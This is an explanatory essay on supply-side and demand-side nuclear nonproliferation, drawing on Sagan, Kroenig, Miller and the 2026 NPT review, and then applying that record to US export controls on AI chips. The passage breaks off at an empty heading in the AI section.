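# Supply-side and demand-side nonproliferation, and what the nuclear record implies for AI governance

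## Why states want nuclear weapons, and what reduces the demand

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Supply-side tools, such as export controls and inspections, make a weapon harder or more expensive to obtain. Demand-side tools, such as a stronger ally's promise of defence, make a government want the weapon less. Governments now face a similar choice over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They can restrict compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. They can also try to keep a model's weights from spreading, since these are the numbers that make up a trained model and anyone with a copy can run it. Or they can try to reduce the motives for racing, which means developing AI faster or less cautiously than one otherwise would because a rival might get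 there first.

### The treaty and a simple rule

Most nonproliferation policy, whether supply-side or demand-side, works through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which dates from 1968 and came into force in 1970. It now has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty recognises five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those other members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out checks, known as safeguards, that nuclear material in civilian plants has not gone into weapons. A member may leave on three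 months' notice if it believes that extraordinary events have put its supreme national interests at risk, as the German broadcaster DW explains.

Inspections act on both supply and demand. They make a secret weapons programme more expensive and riskier, and they reassure each member state that its neighbours are not building nuclear weapons, which removes one reason to build its own.

In a toy model, a government tries to build a nuclear weapon whenever p × B is greater than C. Here p is the chance that the programme succeeds, B is the value the government places on having the weapon, and C is what it expects to lose by trying, including through sanctions. Supply-side tools lower p or raise C, while demand-side tools lower B.

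Suppose the value a government places on the weapon (B) is 100, the cost of pursuing it (C) is 30, and the chance of success (p) is 0.5. Then p × B is 50, which exceeds C, so the government builds. If exporters refuse to sell it key equipment and halve its chance of success, p × B falls to 25 and the government gives up. But denial may also raise B, because leaders may read an embargo as proof that the outside world is hostile, or the bomb may become a matter of national pride. If B rises to 140, p × B is 35 and the government still builds. With these figures, denial fails if it raises B above 120, an increase of more than a fifth. A demand-side tool used alone, with p still at 0.5, would have to lower B to 60.

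The figures are invented, and no real government knows its own p. The rule also treats a state as a single decision-maker with a single B, but scholars disagree about what goes into B and whose wishes it represents.

### Three explanations

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations, or "models", that still shape the debate. He argued that each fits some countries well and others badly.

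Most policymakers and scholars of the time accepted the security model, in which a state builds nuclear weapons because a rival threatens it and it cannot meet the threat any other way. Each new arsenal then threatens other states, so the weapons spread in a chain. The Soviet Union is the clearest example. In August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the heads of the Soviet programme that the balance was gone and that a bomb would remove "a great danger from us". On this view, the most important policy is for the United States to keep its nuclear promises to allies credible, if necessary by threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Article VI hardly matters in this model, because disarmament talks among the great powers do not change the threats that other states face. Sagan questioned the evidence for the model because leaders have an interest in saying that they acted for national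 security, and scholars too often start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it.

India is Sagan's main case for the domestic politics model, in which the bomb serves particular people inside a state, such as scientists who want money and prestige or politicians who want votes. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. A government responding only to threats would have started a crash programme. American intelligence thought that India could test by the late 1960s, but India took ten years. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought an arsenal too expensive, at an estimated $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped the preparatory work. After Sarabhai died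 in 1971, the scientists lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and in May 1974 India exploded its first device. The defence minister had ten days' notice and the foreign minister two. Gandhi was dealing with a recession, riots and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third within a month of the test. Sagan considers this stronger evidence than anyone had offered for the security explanation, though not proof.

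If domestic coalitions make the decision, outsiders can influence it only a little. Sagan suggested deducting the estimated budget of a suspected weapons programme from international loans, and finding other work for its scientists.

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), Etel Solingen, another political scientist, had already worked out which coalitions favour restraint. Banks, exporting firms and a state's monetary agencies want open access to world markets, and they tend to oppose costly defence and energy projects that earn nothing. A government that depends on these groups has reason to drop a nuclear programme that frightens off investors and lenders. The standard examples are Argentina and Brazil, which both began programmes in the 1970s that could have led to weapons and jointly announced in 1990 that they would abandon them. Sagan, who adopts Solingen's account,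 points out that the threat to Argentina had not shrunk. It had lost the Falklands War to a nuclear power in 1982, which ought to have made a bomb more attractive. But both countries now had different governments, backed by different groups.

In the norms model, states seek nuclear weapons for what they symbolize. Sagan compares states with nuclear weapons to small, poor countries that run a national airline because a modern state is supposed to have one. France is his example of a state that built them for status. Its government began secret weapons research in December 1954 and moved money to it in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France out of Egypt. That crisis is usually given as the reason France turned to the bomb. The Soviet threat doesn't explain why France in particular built the bomb either, since West Germany, Italy, Sweden and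 four other capable European states faced the same threat and did not build one.

By the 1990s the prestige had moved elsewhere. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. Its parliament still voted in November 1994 to join the NPT, and the last weapons left in June 1996. Sagan gives the treaty much of the credit. In the 1960s a new nuclear state joined a club of great powers; a Ukrainian bomb would have put the country in the company of Iraq and North Korea. The treaty also made it easier for Western governments to threaten sanctions together, and easier for Ukrainians to accept American money for dismantling the weapons, since they could see it as help in keeping a promise. The policy that follows is for the nuclear powers to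 take Article VI seriously, to rely less on nuclear threats and to offer other routes to prestige. Sagan mentions permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India, on condition that they stay non-nuclear. (India has since tested again, in 1998, and declared itself a nuclear power.)

### Whether security lies underneath

Nearly thirty years later, Farago (2025) re-examined Sagan's cases in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* and came to a different view, that domestic politics and norms matter but security concerns shape them both. Indian supporters and opponents of a bomb did disagree, but Farago argues that threats to India's security settled the dispute. After the Chinese test, Shastri asked the superpowers for nuclear guarantees and told Bhabha to shorten the time needed to build a device. During India's 1965 war with Pakistan, China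 threatened to open a second front. Indira Gandhi also failed to get a satisfactory guarantee, and then came under American pressure during the 1971 war. Sagan had considered India's search for guarantees half-hearted, because Indian officials rejected bilateral ones as incompatible with non-alignment.

Farago argues that the British victory in the Falklands helped bring down Argentina's military government, so a security event lay behind the domestic change. Ukraine insisted on written security assurances before it disarmed. Farago also cites Iran, where Ayatollah Khomeini cut back the nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution and held that nuclear weapons were contrary to Islam. The programme resumed during the eight-year war with Iraq, in which Iraq used chemical weapons and outside powers ignored this.

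Farago's argument is stronger for some of these countries than for others. Iran is a persuasive example, because the norm came from the supreme leader himself and still gave way. South Africa, which built six weapons and destroyed them as apartheid was ending, is less persuasive. Sagan argued that President F. W. de Klerk's government did not want the African National Congress or white extremists to inherit the weapons. Farago counts this fear as a security motive too, but it is hard to think of a decision that so broad a definition would exclude. Farago also cites India and Israel as democracies that acquired nuclear weapons. These examples are evidence against the idea that democracy brings restraint, but Solingen's claim was about economic openness, and India had a heavily protected economy in 1974. The 1998 tests are harder for Solingen to explain, since India had been opening its markets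 for seven years by then.

Sagan and Farago disagree less than they seem to. Sagan conceded that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, and Farago does not explain why seven of France's neighbours held back under the same threat. A threat seems to be present in most decisions to build, but domestic politics and norms have a good deal to do with whether a threatened state builds. Farago advises the United States not to count on norms or democratic institutions alone to restrain allies who face growing nuclear threats, and that advice holds despite the doubts about individual cases.

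### Security guarantees

Sagan turned from supply to demand because export controls can do little about a country that already knows how to build a weapon. In 1996 some fifty-seven states were running or building power or research reactors, and by one estimate about thirty had the industry and expertise to build a weapon in a crash programme, a condition scholars call latency. For such a country, p in the toy calculation is close to 1, so with C at 30 it stays non-nuclear only if B is no higher than about 30. The NPT adds to the number of these countries because it promotes civilian reactors in exchange for inspections.

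The main tool for lowering B has been the security guarantee, in which a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Strategists call this extended deterrence. It gives a state that faces a nuclear-armed rival an alternative to building its own deterrent. A rival that believes the promise does not attack, and an ally that believes it gains little from having its own bomb.

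Allies may doubt a nuclear guarantee because honoring it could expose the guarantor's own cities to attack. In 1959, Charles de Gaulle asked President Eisenhower whether future American presidents would accept the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. Nobody could be certain of the answer once the Soviet Union could strike back at the United States. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) make this doubt part of a general theory. They argue that a state acquires nuclear weapons only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity, and that it is willing only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally will protect it against. They find that historically, only very powerful states and weak states without fully reliable guarantees have decided that the bomb was essential to their security.

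A guarantee can therefore fail because the adversary becomes able to hit the guarantor, or because the guarantor seems to be losing interest. It can also be too weak from the start. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances but did not promise to fight for it, and Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Miller (2024) lists Ukraine among the cases that have made the United States look less trustworthy in nonproliferation bargains, and argues that declining US reliability as a protector is pushing allies towards their own nuclear weapons.

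In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a quantitative analysis of many states with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig count this among the results that confirm what policymakers already believed. The result still calls for some caution because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can strongly affect it. Two of the ten, Britain and France, first tested theirs as NATO members. Guarantors also choose whom to protect, and states with a powerful protector differ from those without one in more ways than the guarantee.

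South Korea's case is a further complication because it shows how coercive an alliance can be. In 1970 the Nixon administration announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops, roughly a third of the American force there. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme, and his government arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States pressed France and South Korea to drop the sale. It threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor and let Park's ministers know that the security relationship was at stake. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the French plant early in 1976, and most of the American troops stayed.

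Demand-side policy was only part of this success. The troop withdrawal had raised B, and the remaining guarantee kept it from rising further, but the United States also lowered p by blocking the plant and raised C by threatening the alliance. It could make that threat only because the alliance was already providing reassurance, so nobody can cleanly say how much of the result came from reassurance and how much from the threat.

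Whether to build nuclear weapons is an open question again in South Korea. Farago notes that public opinion there may support a national deterrent even though the United States is working hard to reassure the country. Some American writers now argue that a few more nuclear-armed allies would serve American interests. Dalton (2026) calls the idea "strategic wishful thinking", but accepts that people are discussing it more seriously than before as threats from Russia, China and North Korea grow.

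Security guarantees can also weaken the norm against nuclear weapons, a problem Sagan expected to grow. To reassure an ally, the United States has to say that nuclear weapons keep countries safe and that it might use them, perhaps first, which conflicts with the message that responsible states can do without them. A policy that reassures South Korea may thus give a politician elsewhere an argument for building a bomb. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) found that an alliance with a nuclear-armed state does more to prevent armed conflict than nuclear weapons stationed on the ally's soil. If so, a guarantor could partly ease the problem by bringing its weapons home, without losing much deterrence. But their result concerns attacks on allies, and an ally may still begin to doubt the guarantee when the weapons leave.

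### The treaty after its 2026 review

Members review the NPT roughly every five years, and the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 exposed this tension. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that several states criticised the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, while Western European governments defended it as compatible with the treaty. The first draft of the final document expressed concern about the practice. According to the United Nations, the fourth revision no longer included that language, or references to no first use and to a successor for New START, the expired treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific disarmament commitments.

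Even the shortened text failed to win consensus, so the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put it forward. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. This was the third review conference in a row to fail, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames regional disputes, since each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single one, and thinks that reviews should not focus on them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts as much weight on the five powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. Both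 can be right, since the five powers' unwillingness left little in the text and the dispute over Iran then blocked it.

The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, and the next review is due in 2031. The more immediate danger to the treaty is that Iran may leave it. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By mid-November Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). On 23 November the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026),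 citing Iran's Fars news agency, reported that the head of the parliament's national security committee had promised to pass an exit law quickly once the country's leaders decided on one.

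## What denying nuclear technology has achieved

Iran got its first research reactor from the United States and its first centrifuges, the machines it uses to enrich uranium, through a Pakistani smuggling network. Exporting governments have tried since the 1970s to prevent transfers like these. The effort is worthwhile only if foreign help has much effect on which states get nuclear weapons.

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at its core. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a basic device, as Kroenig (2009) notes in *Importing the Bomb*. Kroenig uses the term "sensitive nuclear assistance" for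 help with weapon design, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. The term does not cover reactors, uranium mining or scientific exchanges.

### How much outside help matters

Kroenig describes four ways in which such help eases a weapons programme. First, the recipient gets a design that already works, as Pakistan did when China gave it plans for a bomb. Second, it gets people who know how to run the equipment. A centrifuge spins at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers struggle to keep the cylinders from crashing. Chinese technicians stayed at Pakistan's enrichment plant until it was fully working. Third, help saves money, because suppliers with a strategic motive often charge little or nothing, while Iraq spent many billions of dollars and never built a weapon. Fourth, help leaves other governments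 less time to object. France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, and the United States had few ways left to stop the programme by the time American intelligence understood its scale.

To measure the effect, Kroenig assembled data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, a total of 5,901 country-years (one country observed for one year). Twelve countries received sensitive assistance. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received such assistance.

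Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier of the risk, where 1 means no effect. The coefficient for sensitive assistance is 2.093, which makes a recipient's risk 8.1 times that of an otherwise similar state. The table gives the multipliers for the other main factors, with ranges calculated from Kroenig's standard errors.

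| Factor | Coefficient | Risk multiplier | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity | 3.430 | 30.9 | 14 to 66 |
| Enduring rivalry with another state | 2.382 | 10.8 | 0.7 to 158 |
| Sensitive nuclear assistance | 2.093 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Alliance with a nuclear power | −1.800 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.3 |

These multipliers apply to a very low base rate of about one acquisition per 650 country-years (nine in 5,901). Most recipients never built a weapon. North Korea, which tested in 2006, is the only one to have joined the three since 2000.

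Kroenig reads the results as strong support for the supply side and only modest support for the demand side, and he advises scholars to focus more on which states can build the bomb than on which want it. But industrial capacity has by far the largest estimated effect, and Kroenig measures it by whether a country makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. This finding concerns ability, but it is a weak argument for export controls because exporters cannot withhold steel mills and power stations that a country already has.

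The demand-side estimates are also large. Rivalry multiplies the estimated risk by more than assistance does, and an alliance with a nuclear power cuts it by more than four-fifths, consistent with Bleek and Lorber's findings on security guarantees. But both estimates are noisy and significant only at the 10 percent level. That is a reason to be unsure how much demand matters, and Kroenig goes too far in treating it as a sign that demand matters less.

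The estimate for assistance also has weaknesses. It remains statistically significant if Kroenig drops any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data, but not if he drops any two. Kroenig's other work shows that suppliers tend to help states that share an enemy with them, and a state with a dangerous enemy already has a reason to want the bomb. He tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar non-recipients, and the multiplier rose to about 13. But the comparison can only match states on what the data measure, and a yes-or-no variable for rivalry is a crude measure of how threatened Israel felt in 1959.

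### Civilian reactors

Most nuclear trade is civilian and falls outside Kroenig's definition. From the 1950s the United States, through its Atoms for Peace programme, gave reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised to use them peacefully, and other suppliers followed. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, even when the help was as innocuous as training scientists. The effect was stronger among states that also faced security threats. The p × B rule predicts this, because better odds of success hardly matter to a government that places little value on the weapon.

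Fuhrmann's *Guest Post* for the Council on Foreign Relations gives examples from Iran and India. Between 1957 and 1979 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers where technicians can separate plutonium. From 1988 to 1992 Iran secretly ran reprocessing experiments on material from that reactor. The plutonium in India's 1974 nuclear device came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use.

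Kroenig also tested reactor aid and got the opposite result. Countries that had received foreign help with a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. He suggests that the NPT's exchange of civilian technology for restraint may be working.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller narrowed the question to countries that were running or building power reactors. Twenty-eight of those countries never sought a weapon. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 percent a year, against 0.25 percent for those without one. If countries still building their reactors are included in the first group, the order reverses, to 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent, but most of that gap disappears once Miller allows for wealth and industry. Among countries that did seek a weapon,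 four of the nine with an energy programme got one, as did three of the eight without.

Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but also attracts attention and political pressure. In sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of states that were seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 percent of the time if the country had power reactors and 52 percent of the time if it did not. They were not much more accurate about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes far more often. But overestimates also lead to pressure, and the United States imposed sanctions on would-be proliferators with nuclear energy programmes in 29 percent of country-years, compared with 9 percent for those without.

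Supplying power reactors also gives a country leverage it would lack if it had refused to sell, because it can threaten to cut off the fuel. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977, the United States demanded changes to Taiwan's nuclear programme. Most of the Taiwanese officials at one meeting thought they had to accept, because they expected nuclear plants to supply half of the island's electricity soon and the United States controlled the fuel.

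Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they count different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They may have gained trained scientists without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. However, Miller admits that new weapons programmes are so rare that a test like this could miss a real effect.

### Whether the statistics can settle it

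By the time Miller wrote, statistical studies had found more than thirty supposedly significant predictors of proliferation, over three times the number of states that have ever built a nuclear weapon. With so many predictors and so few events, some will fit the past by luck. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested how many of them were reliable. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) describes three techniques he used. Extreme bounds analysis re-estimates a variable's effect alongside many different combinations of the others, to see whether the effect persists. Cross-validation fits a model to some of the cases and tests its predictions on the rest. Random forests repeatedly divide the data to find complicated patterns that ordinary models miss. No variable explained or predicted proliferation consistently, and the published models predicted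 it little better than an extremely simple one.

Bell did not conclude that the variables are irrelevant. A real cause can fail such tests if the study measures it badly or if it works through other causes. Solingen, whose theory about economic coalitions is one of those in question, agrees with most of the criticism and emphasizes the measurement problem. Trade volume is a poor guide to who holds power, so Kroenig's finding that openness to trade has no effect on proliferation is weaker evidence against her theory than it seems. South Korea's President Park, for example, turned towards an export-led economy in 1964, when the country still traded very little. None of Bell's thirty-one variables measured the strength of the coalition favouring openness.

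Solingen and Malnight recommend combining statistics with detailed comparison of cases, which can trace how a decision came about. But a scholar who classifies a country's ruling coalition usually already knows whether the country built a bomb, and may read the evidence to fit. Sagan had the same worry about explanations based on security. Still, statistics alone cannot settle a dispute over ten states, so the answer depends heavily on the history of the technology.

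### The centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the wanted isotope more concentrated near the centre. Each machine raises the concentration only slightly, so a plant passes the gas through many in turn. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied how twenty countries developed the technology. He argues that nearly all states can now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could block.

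*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's comparison of an early American enrichment plant with a later centrifuge plant, which shows how much easier it had become to enrich uranium for a bomb. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and be very hard to detect. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

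Thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary on Kemp by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. That timing helps reconcile his view with Kroenig's result, which rests on three countries that got help before the barrier had gone. China and Israel received it around 1960, and Pakistan from 1974. Kroenig's model assumes that help made as much difference in 1995 as in 1958, which Bell criticised in most of these studies.

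Kemp's "nearly all states" refers to technical requirements, and some governments cannot organise a research programme well enough to meet them. He gives Libya as an example and Iraq as a possible one. Export controls add to the difficulties such countries already have. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp would keep the controls for this reason and because they slow the spread of more advanced centrifuges and other routes to the bomb. He wants governments to put more of their effort into addressing states' motives for seeking the bomb.

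### The supplier groups and the Khan network

Two informal groups of exporting states coordinate most nuclear export controls. The NPT obliges its members to require safeguards when they export nuclear material or equipment specially made for processing it, but does not list the equipment. One of the groups, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 and wrote the list. It became known as the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards.

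The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 test showed that a buyer could use civilian technology to make a nuclear explosive. It included France, which had not joined the NPT and so was not on the Zangger Committee. Members agree by consensus on guidelines, which the IAEA publishes, and each government applies them through its own licensing laws. The guidelines call for particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. A country that buys an enrichment plant must agree not to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent without the supplier's consent. At first a buyer needed safeguards only on what it bought. In 1992 the group began to require them on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, a condition the United States had adopted in 1978, but it exempted contracts from before 3 April 1992.

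The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan evaded these rules. He had worked in the Dutch centrifuge programme and stole its designs for Pakistan, then built a network of suppliers in many countries, first to equip Pakistan and later to sell to others. A licensing office normally sees only one firm's shipment of one kind of part. Most of the companies that supplied Khan did not know what their parts were for, according to Carnegie's account of a 2010 discussion between Kroenig and David Albright, who had each written a book on nuclear trade. Some countries had no export controls. The United Arab Emirates passed its first export control law only when it faced the prospect of needing licences for many more of its US purchases.

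Khan sold Libya a weapon design and a plant with 6,000 centrifuges. In 1987 he offered Iran 2,000 centrifuges, and Iran bought a few. His network also supplied North Korea. The extent of the Pakistani government's involvement matters for policy because export controls are meant to catch firms and smugglers, and can do little about a government that wants the sale to happen. Pakistan denies authorising the sales. Kroenig regards them as state-sponsored, while Albright thinks senior officials backed the transfers to North Korea but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

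Complacency also helped Khan. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) documents that American officials and contractors had warned about small secret centrifuge plants by the early 1960s. Yet Jeffrey Lewis argued at the Wilson Center that until the mid-1990s most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for would-be proliferators.

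Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) that Khan's network, which looks like the clearest failure of denial, slowed proliferation down. Khan stole a design that the European consortium Urenco had already abandoned, and his plans were incomplete and partly wrong. They also lacked the designers' practical knowledge, such as why one material had been chosen over another. Kemp estimates that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed a simpler machine on their own took two years on average. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficulties. Because all the network's customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. The United States and Britain had penetrated the network by 2000 and in 2003 intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which soon gave up its programme.

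Montgomery's argument depends on what the customers would have done without Khan. If Iran would have built the simpler centrifuge by itself, Khan delayed it by years. Libya might never have built one, in which case Khan did help it, though Libya wasted the help. North Korea fits the argument worst, since it chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not make it happen sooner, but his centrifuges have probably enlarged its arsenal since.

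### Latency, hedging and time

Surprisingly few of the many countries that can build a bomb have done so. Some states are latent simply because they have advanced industries. Others hedge, meaning they stay latent on purpose to keep the option open. Sweden designed its early nuclear energy programme partly as a hedge, with plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating electricity. By 1963 its officials had found that reactors using American enriched fuel made more financial sense. That fuel came with inspections, and the weapons option became steadily more expensive to use. In Japan, which received French reprocessing technology in 1971, the nuclear industry came to oppose weapons. Miller reports that after North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials objected even to discussing a Japanese bomb because it might harm their reprocessing plans.

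Hedging is hard to police, because an enrichment plant looks much the same whether its owner wants reactor fuel, the option of building a bomb later, or a bomb now. A state can also move quickly from hedging to seeking a weapon when its motives change. After the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, members of the Iranian parliament debated a change in nuclear doctrine, Euronews reported in 2026. Export controls can do little at that stage, because the state already has most of the technology they are meant to deny.

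Controls can delay the moment when a country reaches this point. Jenkins compares them to a hurdle that makes the work slower and harder without preventing it. Miller argues similarly that sanctions seldom force a government to stop, but leave time for its leader to change, its region to become safer or a better offer to arrive. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries including Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes within the decade under American pressure, and Brazil did so in 1990 under a different government. Pakistan, whose rivalry with India did not ease, turned to Khan's centrifuges and to China, and by Kroenig's dating had assembled its first weapon by 1990.

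Montgomery thinks suppliers can keep delaying proliferation by updating their controls. They tightened controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and again after exposing Khan, and he expects them to respond the same way to new technologies such as 3D printing. But both reforms came late. Iraq had acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War, which began over Kuwait, ended the programme.

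## Denying chips, computing power and model weights

Just as a state needs fissile material to build nuclear weapons, a company needs access to many thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI model. It also needs data and algorithms, but those are information, which people can carry across a border unnoticed. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, license and seize, and very few companies can make the best ones. The American company Nvidia dominates their design, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML that print circuit patterns on silicon. Supporters of chip controls see this concentration as the reason controls can work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the same supply chain but considers its concentration temporary.

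### American rules since 2022

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule mainly on military grounds and mentioned China's use of advanced computers to design nuclear weapons (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with each other, so Nvidia made versions for China that were almost as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A second rule with the same main title, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), tightened the limits from November 2023. It also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

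In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and added a control on the unreleased weights of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

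The Trump administration then loosened one of the older controls. Until January 2026, officials normally refused licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind its Blackwell line. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let them decide case by case. The rule caps an exporter's shipments of a given chip to China at half its shipments to American customers. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test samples and the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter.

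The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly concerns chips outside China. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. It formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

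Congress may soon write some of these restrictions into law. Three bills are due to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
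- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips.

Lawmakers had also pressed for a fourth measure, the Remote Access Security Act, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 5 December, Congress had not voted on the final package, but McGuire expected all three to pass by the end of the year.

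### Megaspeed

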